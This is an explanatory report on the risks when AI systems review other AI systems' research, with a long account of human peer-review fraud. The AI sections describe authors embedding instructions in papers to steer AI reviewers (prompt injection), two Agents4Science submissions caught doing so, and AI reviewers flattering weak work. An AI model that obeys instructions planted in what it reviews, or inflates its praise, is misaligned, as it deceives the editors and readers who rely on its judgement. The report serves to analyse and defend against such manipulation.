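# Integrity risks when AI systems review the research of other AI systems

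## How review works when author and reviewer are both AI systems

Most research goes through peer review before a journal or conference publishes it. Other specialists read the work, list its problems and advise an editor whether to accept it. Some AI systems now run experiments and write papers about the results, and others review papers. When one AI system reviews another's paper, the paper can go from first idea to verdict with very little human reading, so a lot depends on how easily the author can fool the reviewer. Human authors have long cheated human reviewers, and journals and conferences have built up defences designed for human authors and reviewers. Some of these defences may also work for AI systems, but others depend on things an AI system doesn't have, such as a career to lose.

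### From submission to correction

Authors send their manuscript to a journal's editor or, more often in computer science, to the organisers of a conference, who publish the papers they accept. The manuscript first goes through screening, where it can be rejected without a full review, which is known as desk rejection. Software already does much of this screening. The team planning the Alignment journal, a new venue for research on making AI systems behave as intended, surveyed the tools in use. The publisher Springer Nature ran one automated checker on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025, looking for problems such as missing ethics declarations. At the publisher Frontiers, automated integrity checks help stop roughly 35% of submissions before an editor sees them.

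The next step is choosing reviewers. Three quarters of editors in one poll that the same team cited called finding reviewers the hardest part of their job, mostly because people say no. Large conferences use software to match each submission with reviewers based on their past publications. The reviewers then read the paper, nearly always for no pay, and graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the work, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* Reviewers write criticisms and, at most conferences, give a numerical score. Authors often get a chance to reply. An editor, or at a conference an "area chair" responsible for a batch of papers, weighs all of this and makes the decision, which can go against the scores.

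Correction is the last stage and can take years. When a reader spots an error or fraud, the journal prints a correction or retracts the paper, which means formally withdrawing it.

A dishonest author can exploit each of these points. Probably the most important is that reviewers usually see only the finished paper, not the code, data or logs. Under this output-only review, a well-written account of an experiment that never worked can look just like a genuine result.

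The steps of review stay the same when AI systems are both author and reviewer. The author is a research agent, an AI system that plans and runs experiments and writes up the results with little human help. The AI reviewer is a language model that reads a research output and returns criticisms, a score or a decision. Automated alignment research is research by these agents on making AI systems behave as intended. A bad paper in this field can do more harm than usual because developers may rely on it to judge whether a model is safe, and its findings are often hard to check.

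An embedded instruction is text in a submission that tells an AI reviewer what to do, for example to be generous. This kind of cheating has no real counterpart among humans. A human reviewer would be puzzled or angry to find such a line, but a language model may simply comply, because it receives the conference's instructions and the paper as one continuous text and uses all of it to work out what to write next. Security specialists call the general problem prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", so a sentence in the paper can affect the reviewer as if the conference had written it.

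### A conference with AI on both sides

Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025, publicly tested review in which both author and reviewer are AI systems. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes one of the systems that entered, it was the first venue to require AI authorship, while others at most allowed it. Every paper's first author had to be an AI system. Humans could be co-authors, but had to declare how much of the work the AI had done.

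*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), reports that the conference received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers each read all 253 remaining papers and scored them from 1 to 6, using the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Each of the 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or better then went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers considered both the AI and human reviews and accepted 48 papers.

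Before any of this, they had calibrated the reviewers on papers from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, rewording the instructions until the AI scores tracked the human ones as closely as they could manage. All three models got the same instructions. They still came out very different:

| AI reviewer | Mean score, all papers (1 to 6) | Mean distance from the human expert's score, 79 papers |
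|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's average score cleared the 4.0 bar, while GPT-5's was far below it. Because the organisers took a plain average of the three reviewers' scores, a paper that got a 6 from Gemini needed only a 3 from each of the others to get through. *Can AI replace human paper reviewers*, a personal analysis of the public review data, criticises the averaging for the same reason. It also reports that all 751 AI reviews gave their own confidence as 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, even when two reviews reached opposite conclusions about the same paper, so the ratings were no use to an editor.

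The spread extends beyond those three models. Torres (2026), in *No. 032* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes a more recent preprint in which recommendations on the same papers varied sixfold between models. Whoever chooses the model therefore has considerable influence over the outcome.

The three reviewers agreed more on how the papers ranked. The average correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, which is respectable by the standards of peer review. But two reviewers can agree because they both recognise good work or because they both favour the same surface features, and the correlation can't distinguish the two. The human scores are of limited help here. The human experts scored only papers that the AI reviewers had already passed, so nobody knows how many of the other 174 were good.

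The quality of the reviews was mixed. One AI reviewer noticed that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in the table. In another submission, all three found contradictions between the abstract and the body of the paper. These were real errors of a kind that tired humans miss. But Bianchi and colleagues also found flattery, especially from Gemini, which called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless" without any manipulation. The human expert on that paper thought that either the experiments were unfinished or the authors had picked out the positive results.

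Two automated checks ran alongside the reviewers. The first searched the web for every reference in every submission. In 142 of the 253 papers, at least one reference could not be matched. Some of the unmatched references will be real works that the search missed, but language models are known to invent references, and several authors admitted in their disclosures that their systems had done so.

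The second check scanned submissions for embedded instructions and other attempts to steer the reviewers. It caught two papers, neither of which was accepted. Two is a minimum, since the scanner could count only what it recognised. Both papers had human co-authors, so the organisers' account doesn't show whether a person or a research agent wrote the offending text. This matters because a person gaming an AI reviewer is committing a familiar kind of fraud against a new target, while an agent that came up with the idea by itself would be a different problem. Authors declared that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in only 23.3% of submissions, and in 14.9% of the accepted ones, so in most cases a human was involved enough to have written such text.

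### How far AI review has spread

Participants in Agents4Science knew they were joining an experiment. AI review has also developed in two more ordinary settings, within research agents and at conventional conferences.

The best-known research agent is The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The agent proposes ideas and discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the code for the experiments, keeps notes, and turns the notes into a conference-style paper. A built-in AI reviewer then writes five separate reviews of the paper. In a final pass, it acts as the area chair, reading all five reviews and deciding whether to accept or reject the paper.

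*The AI Scientist* (2024) tested the first version of that reviewer, which used GPT-4o, on 500 old ICLR papers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score. Individual human reviewers also agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14 between two reviewers' scores. The comparison slightly favors the AI reviewer, because an average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's score and so easier to match.

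The newer version looks better, and its errors are more interesting than its accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen the decisions in training. They report balanced accuracy, which takes the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects, and averages the two. The AI reviewer scored 0.66. So did human reviewers, in a study where NeurIPS measured how well they agreed with one another. The same 0.66 hides opposite habits:

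| | Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | Rejects a paper that the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (NeurIPS 2021) | 17% | 52% |
| AI reviewer (ICLR 2025 papers) | 52% | 17% |

When they erred, the human reviewers mostly rejected good papers, while the AI reviewer mostly accepted weak ones. The two rows come from different conferences, so the exact gap deserves some caution, but the direction is clear. Someone trying to get a bad paper accepted would have a much better chance with the AI reviewer.

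Lu and colleagues also submitted three of their agent's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organisers' consent. The team had picked the three by hand from a larger pool. One scored 6, 7 and 6 and would very likely have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The workshop was not very selective, since it accepted 70% of submissions.

The largest deployment of AI review so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Submissions had doubled in a year to more than 30,000. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review. All the reviews together took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. The system went through each paper five times, looking in turn at the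 problem the paper claimed to solve, its presentation, its evaluations, the correctness of its mathematics and algorithms, and its significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for related papers. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

The organisers limited this AI reviewer's role. It gave no score or recommendation, and it did not replace any human reviewer. At least two people also reviewed each paper, and the senior members who decided which papers went forward could read the AI review or ignore it.

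A survey drew 5,834 responses, each about a single human or AI review. On a scale from -2 to +2, AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their biggest lead was in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), and their biggest shortfall was in overemphasising minor issues (0.38 points). Among the committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised a concern that a human would have struggled to find, and 49.4% that it had missed something a human would likely have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review changed their view of the paper. Responding was voluntary, so the results may overrepresent people with strong feelings. But they are consistent with the view of James Zou, one of the organisers of Agents4Science, in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is good at spotting gaps but people are still needed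 for judgement calls.

In a second test with a known answer, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in published papers and counted how many the system reported. The system found 64%, while the same sort of model working from a single prompt found 43%. Better engineering produced a large gain, but the system still missed more than a third of the planted errors.

Another conference, CHI 2027, the main one on how people interact with computers, is piloting AI-assisted tools while keeping humans responsible for reviewing (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*). Bans on AI are only partly effective. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) reports that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under a no-AI rule at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 said they had used a language model anyway. Authors therefore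 can't be sure that a nominally human review was written by a human.

The venues where AI systems review each other's research have multiplied. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 936 research agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another and founded their own journal. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents did the last step of peer review without anyone making them, publicly correcting their own claims before publication. MoltJournal, listed in *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), is a preprint server with no editor-in-chief, where agents submit, review and revise under rules that software enforces. An agent earns the right to publish there by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate.

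For AI safety, the closest case is Mirror, "a fully automated journal of AI interpretability", the field that studies what goes on inside AI models. Language models conduct and write all of its research, and other language models are the subject. According to the aims quoted in the Living Library's *Mirror* entry, the founders want the papers to become training data for later systems that do interpretability, safety and alignment research. They also argue that AI readers can absorb small and confirmatory findings in quantities that no human could. If the papers are used this way, a false finding that gets past review may end up in the training data for the next generation of research agents, possibly without any human having read it.

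### Good reviews and reviewers that resist cheating

The strongest evidence for AI review comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, who deliberately compared AI reviews with strong human ones. They took 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to write long, helpful reviews of colleagues' drafts. Former editors of major journals told them that these were among the best reviews they had seen. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one AI review per paper. In one version of the test, it had the same guidelines as the humans and no tools. In another, it had a specially written prompt and web access.

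King and Worthington measured quality by using a second model from a different company, GPT-5.5, as a blind judge. GPT-5.5 first read only the paper and decided which topics mattered, then compared the two reviews on those topics and overall. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time, and that three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, preferred it in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and cited no fabricated sources. The AI reviews still came out ahead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

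The biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, so one model's approval of another's review proves little, and that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a real reviewer would. Li adds that no study has tested AI reviews in a realistic review cycle, where authors must answer every point. The first objection has some force even after the rewriting test, because that test removes a shared style but not a shared idea of what counts as a good criticism. The result of 26 out of 30 is harder to dismiss, though the sample is small. The wider evidence is mixed. King and Worthington themselves cite one comparison, on 119 medical articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points, and another, at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated the AI reviews higher on most criteria.

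Even if King and Worthington are right that AI reviews are better on average, that wouldn't show that the reviews are safe to rely on when an author is dishonest. The papers were drafts that people sent to rapidPeer to find out what was wrong with them before submitting, so those people had nothing to gain by fooling the reviewer. The average therefore measures how well a reviewer does when nobody is trying to deceive it.

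An AI reviewer's accuracy on ordinary papers doesn't show how well it resists cheating, because a cheat chooses what to submit. Suppose a reviewer catches nearly every honest mistake but gives top marks to any submission containing a certain phrase. It would outperform every human expert on a sample of ordinary papers, but that result would be worthless once somebody found the phrase. Human reviewers have weaknesses too, but these differ from person to person, and an author rarely knows who will read the paper or gets to test tricks on them beforehand. When one model reviews every submission, a trick that works once may work on all of them, and the author can often practise on a copy of the same model. In *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, published in Science News, Ananya (2026) describes AI as a possible way out of the peer-review crisis that brings problems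 of its own.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI reviewer's prompt should be public. Biswas and colleagues withheld the exact prompts of the AAAI-26 reviewer to make it harder for authors to tailor papers to it or inject instructions. Some respondents to their survey already feared that authors would write for the AI's preferences at the expense of the science. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with the paper. As Turner describes the scheme, the editor would also have a second AI review from a private prompt. The public prompt would surely help honest authors improve their papers, but it would also give dishonest authors unlimited practice, and the editor would have to rely on the private prompt to catch what they had tailored to the public one.

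## Fake reviewers and collusion rings in human peer review

Some authors have controlled the reviews of their own papers, so they didn't need to fool a reviewer. Around 2012, publishers began to catch authors who had reviewed their own papers or had friends do it. Publishers have since retracted thousands of papers because of rigged reviews. In the early cases, individual researchers used invented email addresses. Later cases involved companies that sold favourable reviews and rings that included journal editors.

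### Authors who reviewed their own papers

Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers because editors are busy and, in a narrow field, the author often knows best who is qualified. One biochemist quoted in *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, a 2014 Scientific American feature reprinted from Nature, said most of the journals she submitted to wanted at least five names. Authors also supplied an email address for each person. One widely used system sent the login details to that address, so anyone who opened the message could sign in as the named expert without further checks.

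Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher in South Korea, used this gap to review his own work. His publisher, Informa Healthcare, explained the method in *Korean plant compound researcher faked email addresses* (2012), an article on Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers. Moon suggested himself or his colleagues as reviewers under false identities. Some of the names belonged to real scientists, so an editor who looked them up would find a genuine expert, but the email accounts belonged to Moon or his associates. The reviews were almost always favourable but also suggested improvements, as real reviews do.

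Claudiu Supuran, who edited one of the journals, noticed that nearly all the reviews of Moon's papers came back within 24 hours. When he asked Moon about it, Moon admitted writing some of them. Informa's journals later retracted 28 papers. The total of 35 often given for Moon includes seven older retractions for errors in the research, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction count grows to 35 for scientist who faked emails* (2012).

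Even the count of 28 affected papers depends partly on Moon's honesty, because Informa sent him a list of his papers and asked which were affected. Moon accepted blame but argued that the editors should have checked who the reviewers were. Informa apparently agreed, and told editors to get at least one review from somebody the author had not suggested and to be suspicious of short, positive reviews that arrive very quickly.

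A much larger case began in May 2013, when an author told Ali Nayfeh, the editor of the Journal of Vibration and Control, about emails from two people who claimed to be reviewing the author's paper. Reviewers don't normally contact authors, and these two wrote from generic Gmail addresses. The publisher, SAGE, wrote to the real scientists at their institutions. One replied that he hadn't sent the email and didn't work in the field.

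About 20 SAGE employees took part in an investigation that lasted 14 months. Each Gmail address belonged to an account in the review software, so they could list every paper the account had submitted or reviewed. They compared the wording of the reviews, the reviewers each author had suggested, the reference lists and the time each review took, which was sometimes only a few minutes. Scientific American reports that they found 130 suspicious accounts. In 60 papers, they found evidence of rigged reviews, authors citing one another in a ring, or both.

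Peter Chen, an engineer in Taiwan, co-authored nearly all of these papers. SAGE concluded in a statement that he had reviewed his own paper under an alias at least once (infoDOCKET, *SAGE Retracts 60 Articles in Peer Review and Citation Ring*, 2014). It retracted all 60 papers, even where an author may have known nothing about the ring. For most of them, the journal had originally used only reviewers the authors suggested. It continued to accept such suggestions afterwards, but with more checks.

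In 2012, an unknown person got into an editor's account at the Elsevier journal Optics & Laser Technology and assigned papers to fake reviewers, without relying on authors' suggestions. Elsevier retracted 11 papers. It did not implicate their authors, and it let them resubmit.

### Companies that supplied the reviewers

Moon and Chen each used fake identities to help their own papers, but a case discovered in November 2014 looked more like a business. The publisher BioMed Central found about 50 papers in its system with fake suggested reviewers, and five of the papers had already come out, according to Retraction Watch's *The Peer Review Scam*. The authors had no obvious connection with one another but suggested suspiciously similar reviewers, so BioMed Central inferred that a third party was probably involved.

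BioMed Central's *Inappropriate manipulation of peer review* (2015) reports that some agencies that offered to polish an author's English or handle the submission also seemed to be supplying reviewers. Authors named agencies that guaranteed a favourable review for a fee. BioMed Central couldn't tell whether the affected papers' authors knew about this or had innocently paid for help with their English.

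BioMed Central searched all its journals and raised its count of affected published papers from five to 43, all of which it retracted. Retraction Watch's *BioMed Central retracting 43 papers for fake peer review* reports that the publisher also contacted institutions about 60 rejected papers that seemed to be part of the same scheme. So inventing a reviewer didn't guarantee acceptance, and a count of retractions leaves out the failed attempts.

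Jigisha Patel of BioMed Central told the Washington Post that the fake reviews "were actually very convincing" (Barbash, 2015). Staff became suspicious because of a pattern of odd email addresses. BioMed Central then removed the form that let authors enter reviewers' details directly. Authors could still suggest reviewers in a cover letter, preferably with an institutional address that an editor could verify.

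Other publishers found similar problems. Springer, which owned BioMed Central, announced in *Retraction of articles from Springer journals* (2015) that it was withdrawing 64 papers from ten of its other journals. Springer had found fake email addresses during editorial checks, then fabricated reviews when it investigated further. By that point publishers had retracted more than 230 papers over faked reviews, a kind of fraud that few editors had heard of three years earlier. Retraction Watch's *64 more papers retracted for fake reviews, this time from Springer journals* (2015) puts this at about 15% of all retractions since 2012.

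Springer's worst case of fake peer review was at the cancer journal Tumor Biology. The publisher investigated the journal in 2015, retracted 25 of its papers in 2016 for compromised reviews and other problems, and began extra screening of new papers. The screening turned up names of fake reviewers that the investigation had missed. Staff then rechecked the published papers by hand, and Springer retracted another 107 in April 2017. Retraction Watch's *A new record* (2017) put the total number of retractions for fake reviews across all publishers at around 450.

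The method was the same one Moon had used five years earlier. The suggested reviewers had the names of real researchers but false email addresses. Springer contacted some of these researchers, who confirmed that they had not reviewed the papers, according to Caixin's *Retraction of Cancer Papers Highlights Corruption in Chinese Academia* (2017). The papers dated from 2012 to 2016, so some had been available to cancer researchers for about five years. Retraction Watch's *Springer purge fake reviews takes 10 neuroscience papers* (2017) reports that the same investigation led Springer to 12 papers on brain cancer in a second journal.

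### Guest editors at Hindawi

Hindawi, a publisher that Wiley bought in 2021, was vulnerable to dishonest guest editors. It published many special issues, which are collections of papers on a single theme, usually run by guest editors from outside the journal's regular board. A dishonest guest editor can pick compliant reviewers for any paper, so nobody has to trick the editor with a false email address.

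The investigation began in April 2022, when the chief editor of one journal raised concerns about some papers in a special issue. Hindawi's research integrity team checked the rest of the journal and found the same suspicious people involved in many of its papers. The team also found them at other Hindawi journals, using software it had recently built to show reviewer activity across all of the publisher's journals. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) lists the signs: duplicated text in reviews, reviews returned extremely quickly, a few individuals who had written a great many reviews, and misuse of the databases that publishers consult to vet reviewers.

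In September 2022 Hindawi announced that it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals. It based the decision on reviewer activity alone and did not have to show that anything in the papers was false, so it could act on hundreds of papers at once. The total is therefore a count of papers with compromised reviews, and some of the research may have been sound.

After the 511 retractions, Hindawi announced another 1,200 in April 2023, and by December it had retracted more than 8,000 papers that year. According to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023), this was more than all publishers combined had ever retracted in a single year. Many came from paper mills, businesses that produce fake or low-grade papers and sell authorship of them. Wiley estimated the lost revenue at $35–40 million for the financial year and decided to drop the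 Hindawi name. Clarivate, which runs one of the main indexes of scientific journals, removed 19 Hindawi journals from it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security* (2023).

It is unclear how many guest editors were complicit. Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi's mass retraction of "Special Issues" papers* (2023) describes them as "either asleep at the wheel or perhaps knowingly looking the other way". Some issues were probably fraudulent from the start. George Washington University's *Paper mills*, which summarises a journalistic investigation from January 2024, reports that paper mills sometimes engineered entire special issues. Publishers also had a reason not to look too closely, since authors pay a fee for each paper in an open-access journal.

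The warning signs were public and easy to see. One Hindawi journal, Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing, had been publishing about 200 papers a year. By October 2022 it had published 2,429 that year, mostly in special issues, according to EdCentral's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022). Guest-editor scams had also been reported before. In the timeline given by *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, Retraction Watch described one in June 2021 as the fourth such case on public record. A month later, Elsevier was considering retracting about 400 papers because of similar scams.

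Hindawi banned the people it identified, but its vice president Richard Bennett warned that closing down a ring at one publisher can move the problem to another. Large cases have continued elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *A new journal record* reports that one Sage journal has retracted more than 1,500 papers, 678 of them in the latest batch. The reasons included authors and reviewers whom nobody could verify.

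### Collusion rings and stolen identities in computer science

Large computer science conferences choose reviewers differently, which created a different opening for fraud. Reviewers see the submissions' titles and abstracts and "bid" on those they feel qualified to review. Software then assigns the papers based on the bids and any conflicts of interest that reviewers have declared. The authors' names are hidden, so in theory reviewers don't know whose papers they are bidding on.

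A collusion ring is a group of authors and reviewers who arrange to review one another's papers favourably. Michael Littman described how one worked in *Collusion rings threaten the integrity of computer science research* (Communications of the ACM, 2021). Members shared the titles of their papers, hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review them, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those assigned the papers wrote very positive reviews, and some may also have lobbied the area chairs privately.

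When ring members learned who else was reviewing a paper and thought they could influence those reviewers, they occasionally sent them threatening emails. Some members temporarily changed their names in the conference software during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers. Littman also suggested that some were junior researchers whom senior colleagues had trapped into taking part.

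Littman wouldn't name the conference because he thought it could do more harm than good. Readers therefore can't check the case, and he relied on the organisers' own analysis. But Times Higher Education's *Researchers plot promotions using conference collusion rings* reports that three conferences in 2019 had found evidence of such practices, and that many more researchers contacted Littman after the article came out.

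Part of the motive was that honest work was often rejected. These conferences accepted only 15–25% of papers, and careers depended on the result. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same 10% of submissions. One committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. Authors who think acceptance depends largely on chance may feel less guilty about cheating to improve their odds.

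Dishonest researchers then began using false identities to try to get assigned their own papers to review. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok et al., 2025) reports that staff at OpenReview, the platform most top AI conferences use to run their reviewing, found 94 reviewer or senior reviewer profiles with false identities in investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. A dishonest researcher would volunteer as a reviewer under another researcher's name, listing that person's publications and employer but an email address that the dishonest researcher controlled. Some people created several such profiles to improve their chances.

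The fake profiles used institutional email addresses, which publishers had spent a decade telling editors to trust. OpenReview had sent a confirmation link to all 94 addresses, and someone had clicked each one. Ninety-two of the addresses were at reputable universities, and the other two used the web domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses under other names, and in many cases the dishonest researcher had done this to impersonate someone. Clicking the link showed that a person controlled the address, but not that they were the expert named in the profile.

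Shah and colleagues also point out that many conferences automatically import last year's reviewer list, so a fake reviewer who goes unnoticed once may keep getting invited back. Conferences have responded by strengthening identity checks and partly randomizing who reviews what. Neither measure would stop a real reviewer from taking a bribe. *ECHO* (2026) describes reports of attempted collusion, intimidation and bribery aimed at reviewers after a recent incident, and treats them as evidence that anonymity protects reviewers from such pressure as well as from awkwardness.

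That anonymity may be weakening. Some conferences publish the anonymous papers and reviews while reviewing is still going on, and many reviewers have submitted papers of their own. *ECHO* tests whether the public text alone can place a reviewer's own paper near the top of a short list of candidates. If this works reliably, someone who wants to bribe a reviewer wouldn't need a leak to find out whom to approach.

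### Editors who accepted too many retracted papers

Most of these investigations started with one suspicious person or journal. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, instead searched a whole journal for suspicious editors. They chose PLOS ONE, a very large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. Their data covered 18,329 editors and 276,956 papers published since 2006. The journal had retracted 702 of the papers, and 2,241 had comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report possible problems.

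An honest editor who handles many papers will accept some bad ones, so Richardson and colleagues compared each editor's retractions with the number expected by chance. If an editor accepted n papers in a given year, and the journal eventually retracted a share p of that year's papers, the expected number for that year is n × p. These are added up over all the editor's years. A Poisson binomial test then gives the probability that the editor would have at least that many retractions by chance alone.

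PLOS ONE has retracted about 0.25% of its papers, so an editor who accepted 100 papers would have about 0.25 retractions on average. Roughly one such editor in 150,000 would have five or more by chance. The researchers tested more than 18,000 editors, and an ordinary threshold would flag a few of them by chance, so they set a stricter one that should keep false alarms to about 5% of the editors flagged.

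The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for PubPeer comments. The study also counted editors whose own submissions went unusually often to other flagged editors, which brought the total to 45 people, or 0.25% of all editors. They had handled 1.3% of PLOS ONE's papers but 30.2% of its 702 retracted ones. More than half had also written papers that the journal retracted.

Richardson and colleagues found a tightly connected group of PLOS ONE editors who served between 2020 and 2023, worked at institutions in four countries, and sent most of their own submissions to each other. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers that this group accepted, with almost identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review. The study also flagged 21 authors whose papers went to the suspicious editors more often than chance would explain. It could reliably identify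 only 8.8% of the journal's authors, so there may well be other such authors.

The test treats each retraction as a separate event, which is a weakness. If a journal becomes suspicious of one editor and withdraws a batch of that editor's papers, the editor's retraction count will look extremely unlikely under the test, even though much of the evidence comes from a single decision. The identical notices suggest this happened here. PubPeer comments help a little because they come from outside the journal, but people who hunt for fraud also tend to work through a suspected editor's papers one after another. The 30.2% figure is also high partly because the researchers picked out editors with unusual numbers of retractions or comments. But it is harder to dismiss the pairings between editors and the number of editors who have had their own papers retracted.

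The same method also flagged 53 editors for retractions across the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised papers. Six of the editors were flagged at more than one journal. Fast acceptance was a weaker sign of collusion than the earlier cases might suggest. At PLOS ONE, 88 editors accepted unusually many papers within 30 days, but only seven authors sent papers to those editors unusually often. Some of these editors were probably fast because the journal had once encouraged it.

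Richardson and colleagues also followed a business called ARDA, which listed journals where it could guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the index Scopus dropped a group of these journals, ARDA replaced them with others, so Bennett's warning about rings moving elsewhere was correct for at least one company.

### How the fraud came to light

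Except in the break-in at Optics & Laser Technology, the fraud relied on a role that the author could influence, by suggesting a reviewer, becoming a guest editor or volunteering to review. Safeguards that protected one of these roles left the others open to abuse. The most useful questions to ask about any review process are probably who picks the reviewers and how an author could affect that choice.

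Reading the papers rarely exposed the fraud. Hindawi's chief editor started with some worrying papers, but the publisher found most of the others through records of who had reviewed what and how quickly. At the other publishers, the first clue was an email address, a turnaround time or a complaint. A reader has little to notice, because a fake review can be as sensible as a real one and the paper may be good.

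Some of these clues would be useless if the reviewers were AI systems. A review that arrives in minutes would no longer be suspicious, because language models normally work that fast. Repeated wording helped Hindawi find collusion rings, but one model reviewing a thousand papers may repeat itself without any fraud. Repeated pairings of the same authors and reviewers would still be informative if the organisers knew who was running each account. A person who can open 130 accounts by hand could presumably open many more with software.

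Discovery was also slow, and the first count was usually far too low:

| Publisher or journal | First count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| BioMed Central | 5 published papers (November 2014) | 43 (March 2015) |
| Tumor Biology | 25 retractions (2016) | 107 more (April 2017) |
| Hindawi | 511 planned retractions (September 2022) | over 8,000 retractions in 2023 |

These numbers grew because people kept looking for fraud. A journal with no retractions may have published none or may never have checked, so it is hard to say how common the fraud is or how fast it is growing. Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected paper-mill papers was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for scientific papers in general. They acknowledge that the fraud may always have been widespread and that people may have only recently started to detect it.

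Journals may not act even when somebody reports a problem. In another part of the study, Richardson and colleagues examined 2,213 papers that PubPeer users had linked through duplicated images. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of them.

All of this evidence comes from people who got caught, and many of them were careless. Moon returned his reviews overnight, and somebody in the SAGE case emailed an author from a Gmail account. A ring that avoided these mistakes would not appear in any of the counts, so these cases don't show that rigged reviews are usually easy to spot from the metadata.

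## Choosing reviewers so that authors cannot

A careful ring may leave no trace, so journals and conferences also try to keep authors from influencing who reviews them. They check or refuse reviewers suggested by authors, verify reviewers' identities, exclude people with ties to the authors, and make part of the selection random. AI reviewers create a new form of the problem, because whoever runs the model can also write its instructions and decide what it reads.

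### Names that authors put forward

Journals accept papers much more often when authors suggest the reviewers. AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review* covers more than 35,000 manuscripts submitted to the physics publisher's 37 journals between January 2024 and June 2025. The journals accepted 89% of papers when authors had suggested all the reviewers, 78% when they had suggested some, and 61% when they had suggested none.

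Much of this gap may have causes other than lenient reviewing. For example, editors might rely more on authors' suggestions for papers they already like. Comparing reviewers of the same manuscript is a better guide. Author-suggested reviewers recommended rejection 12% of the time, compared with 18% for reviewers the editor found. The suggested reviewers were therefore more lenient, but by much less than the acceptance rates imply.

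AIP Publishing advises editors to keep taking authors' suggestions but to mix suggested reviewers with ones the editors choose. Other publishers have gone further. F1000 used to refuse to publish a paper until its author had named five reviewers. Its own staff now find reviewers, and authors' suggestions are optional. Lawrence's *Refreshing the F1000 model* gives the main reason for the change as the trouble the old rule caused authors, not fraud. F1000 found that the change made reviewing faster. Retraction Watch's *Why one journal will no longer accept author-suggested reviewers* (2018) reports that a Wiley journal that stopped taking suggestions had seen no difference in how quickly its editors invited the two kinds of reviewer. So the usual argument for suggestions, that they save editors time, looks fairly weak.

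*Recognising peer review manipulation*, a guide from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), recommends that journals that still accept reviewers suggested by authors check each person's qualifications and email address. *Best Practices for Peer Reviewer Selection and Contact*, from the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME), gives much the same advice as Informa gave its editors after the Moon case.

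### Checking who the reviewer is

Lloyd (2026) reports in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* that most editorial platforms still accept personal email addresses and check little else, even as publishers spend heavily on software that inspects manuscripts. Lloyd's company sells identity services, so this isn't a neutral view, but the fake profiles at OpenReview support it.

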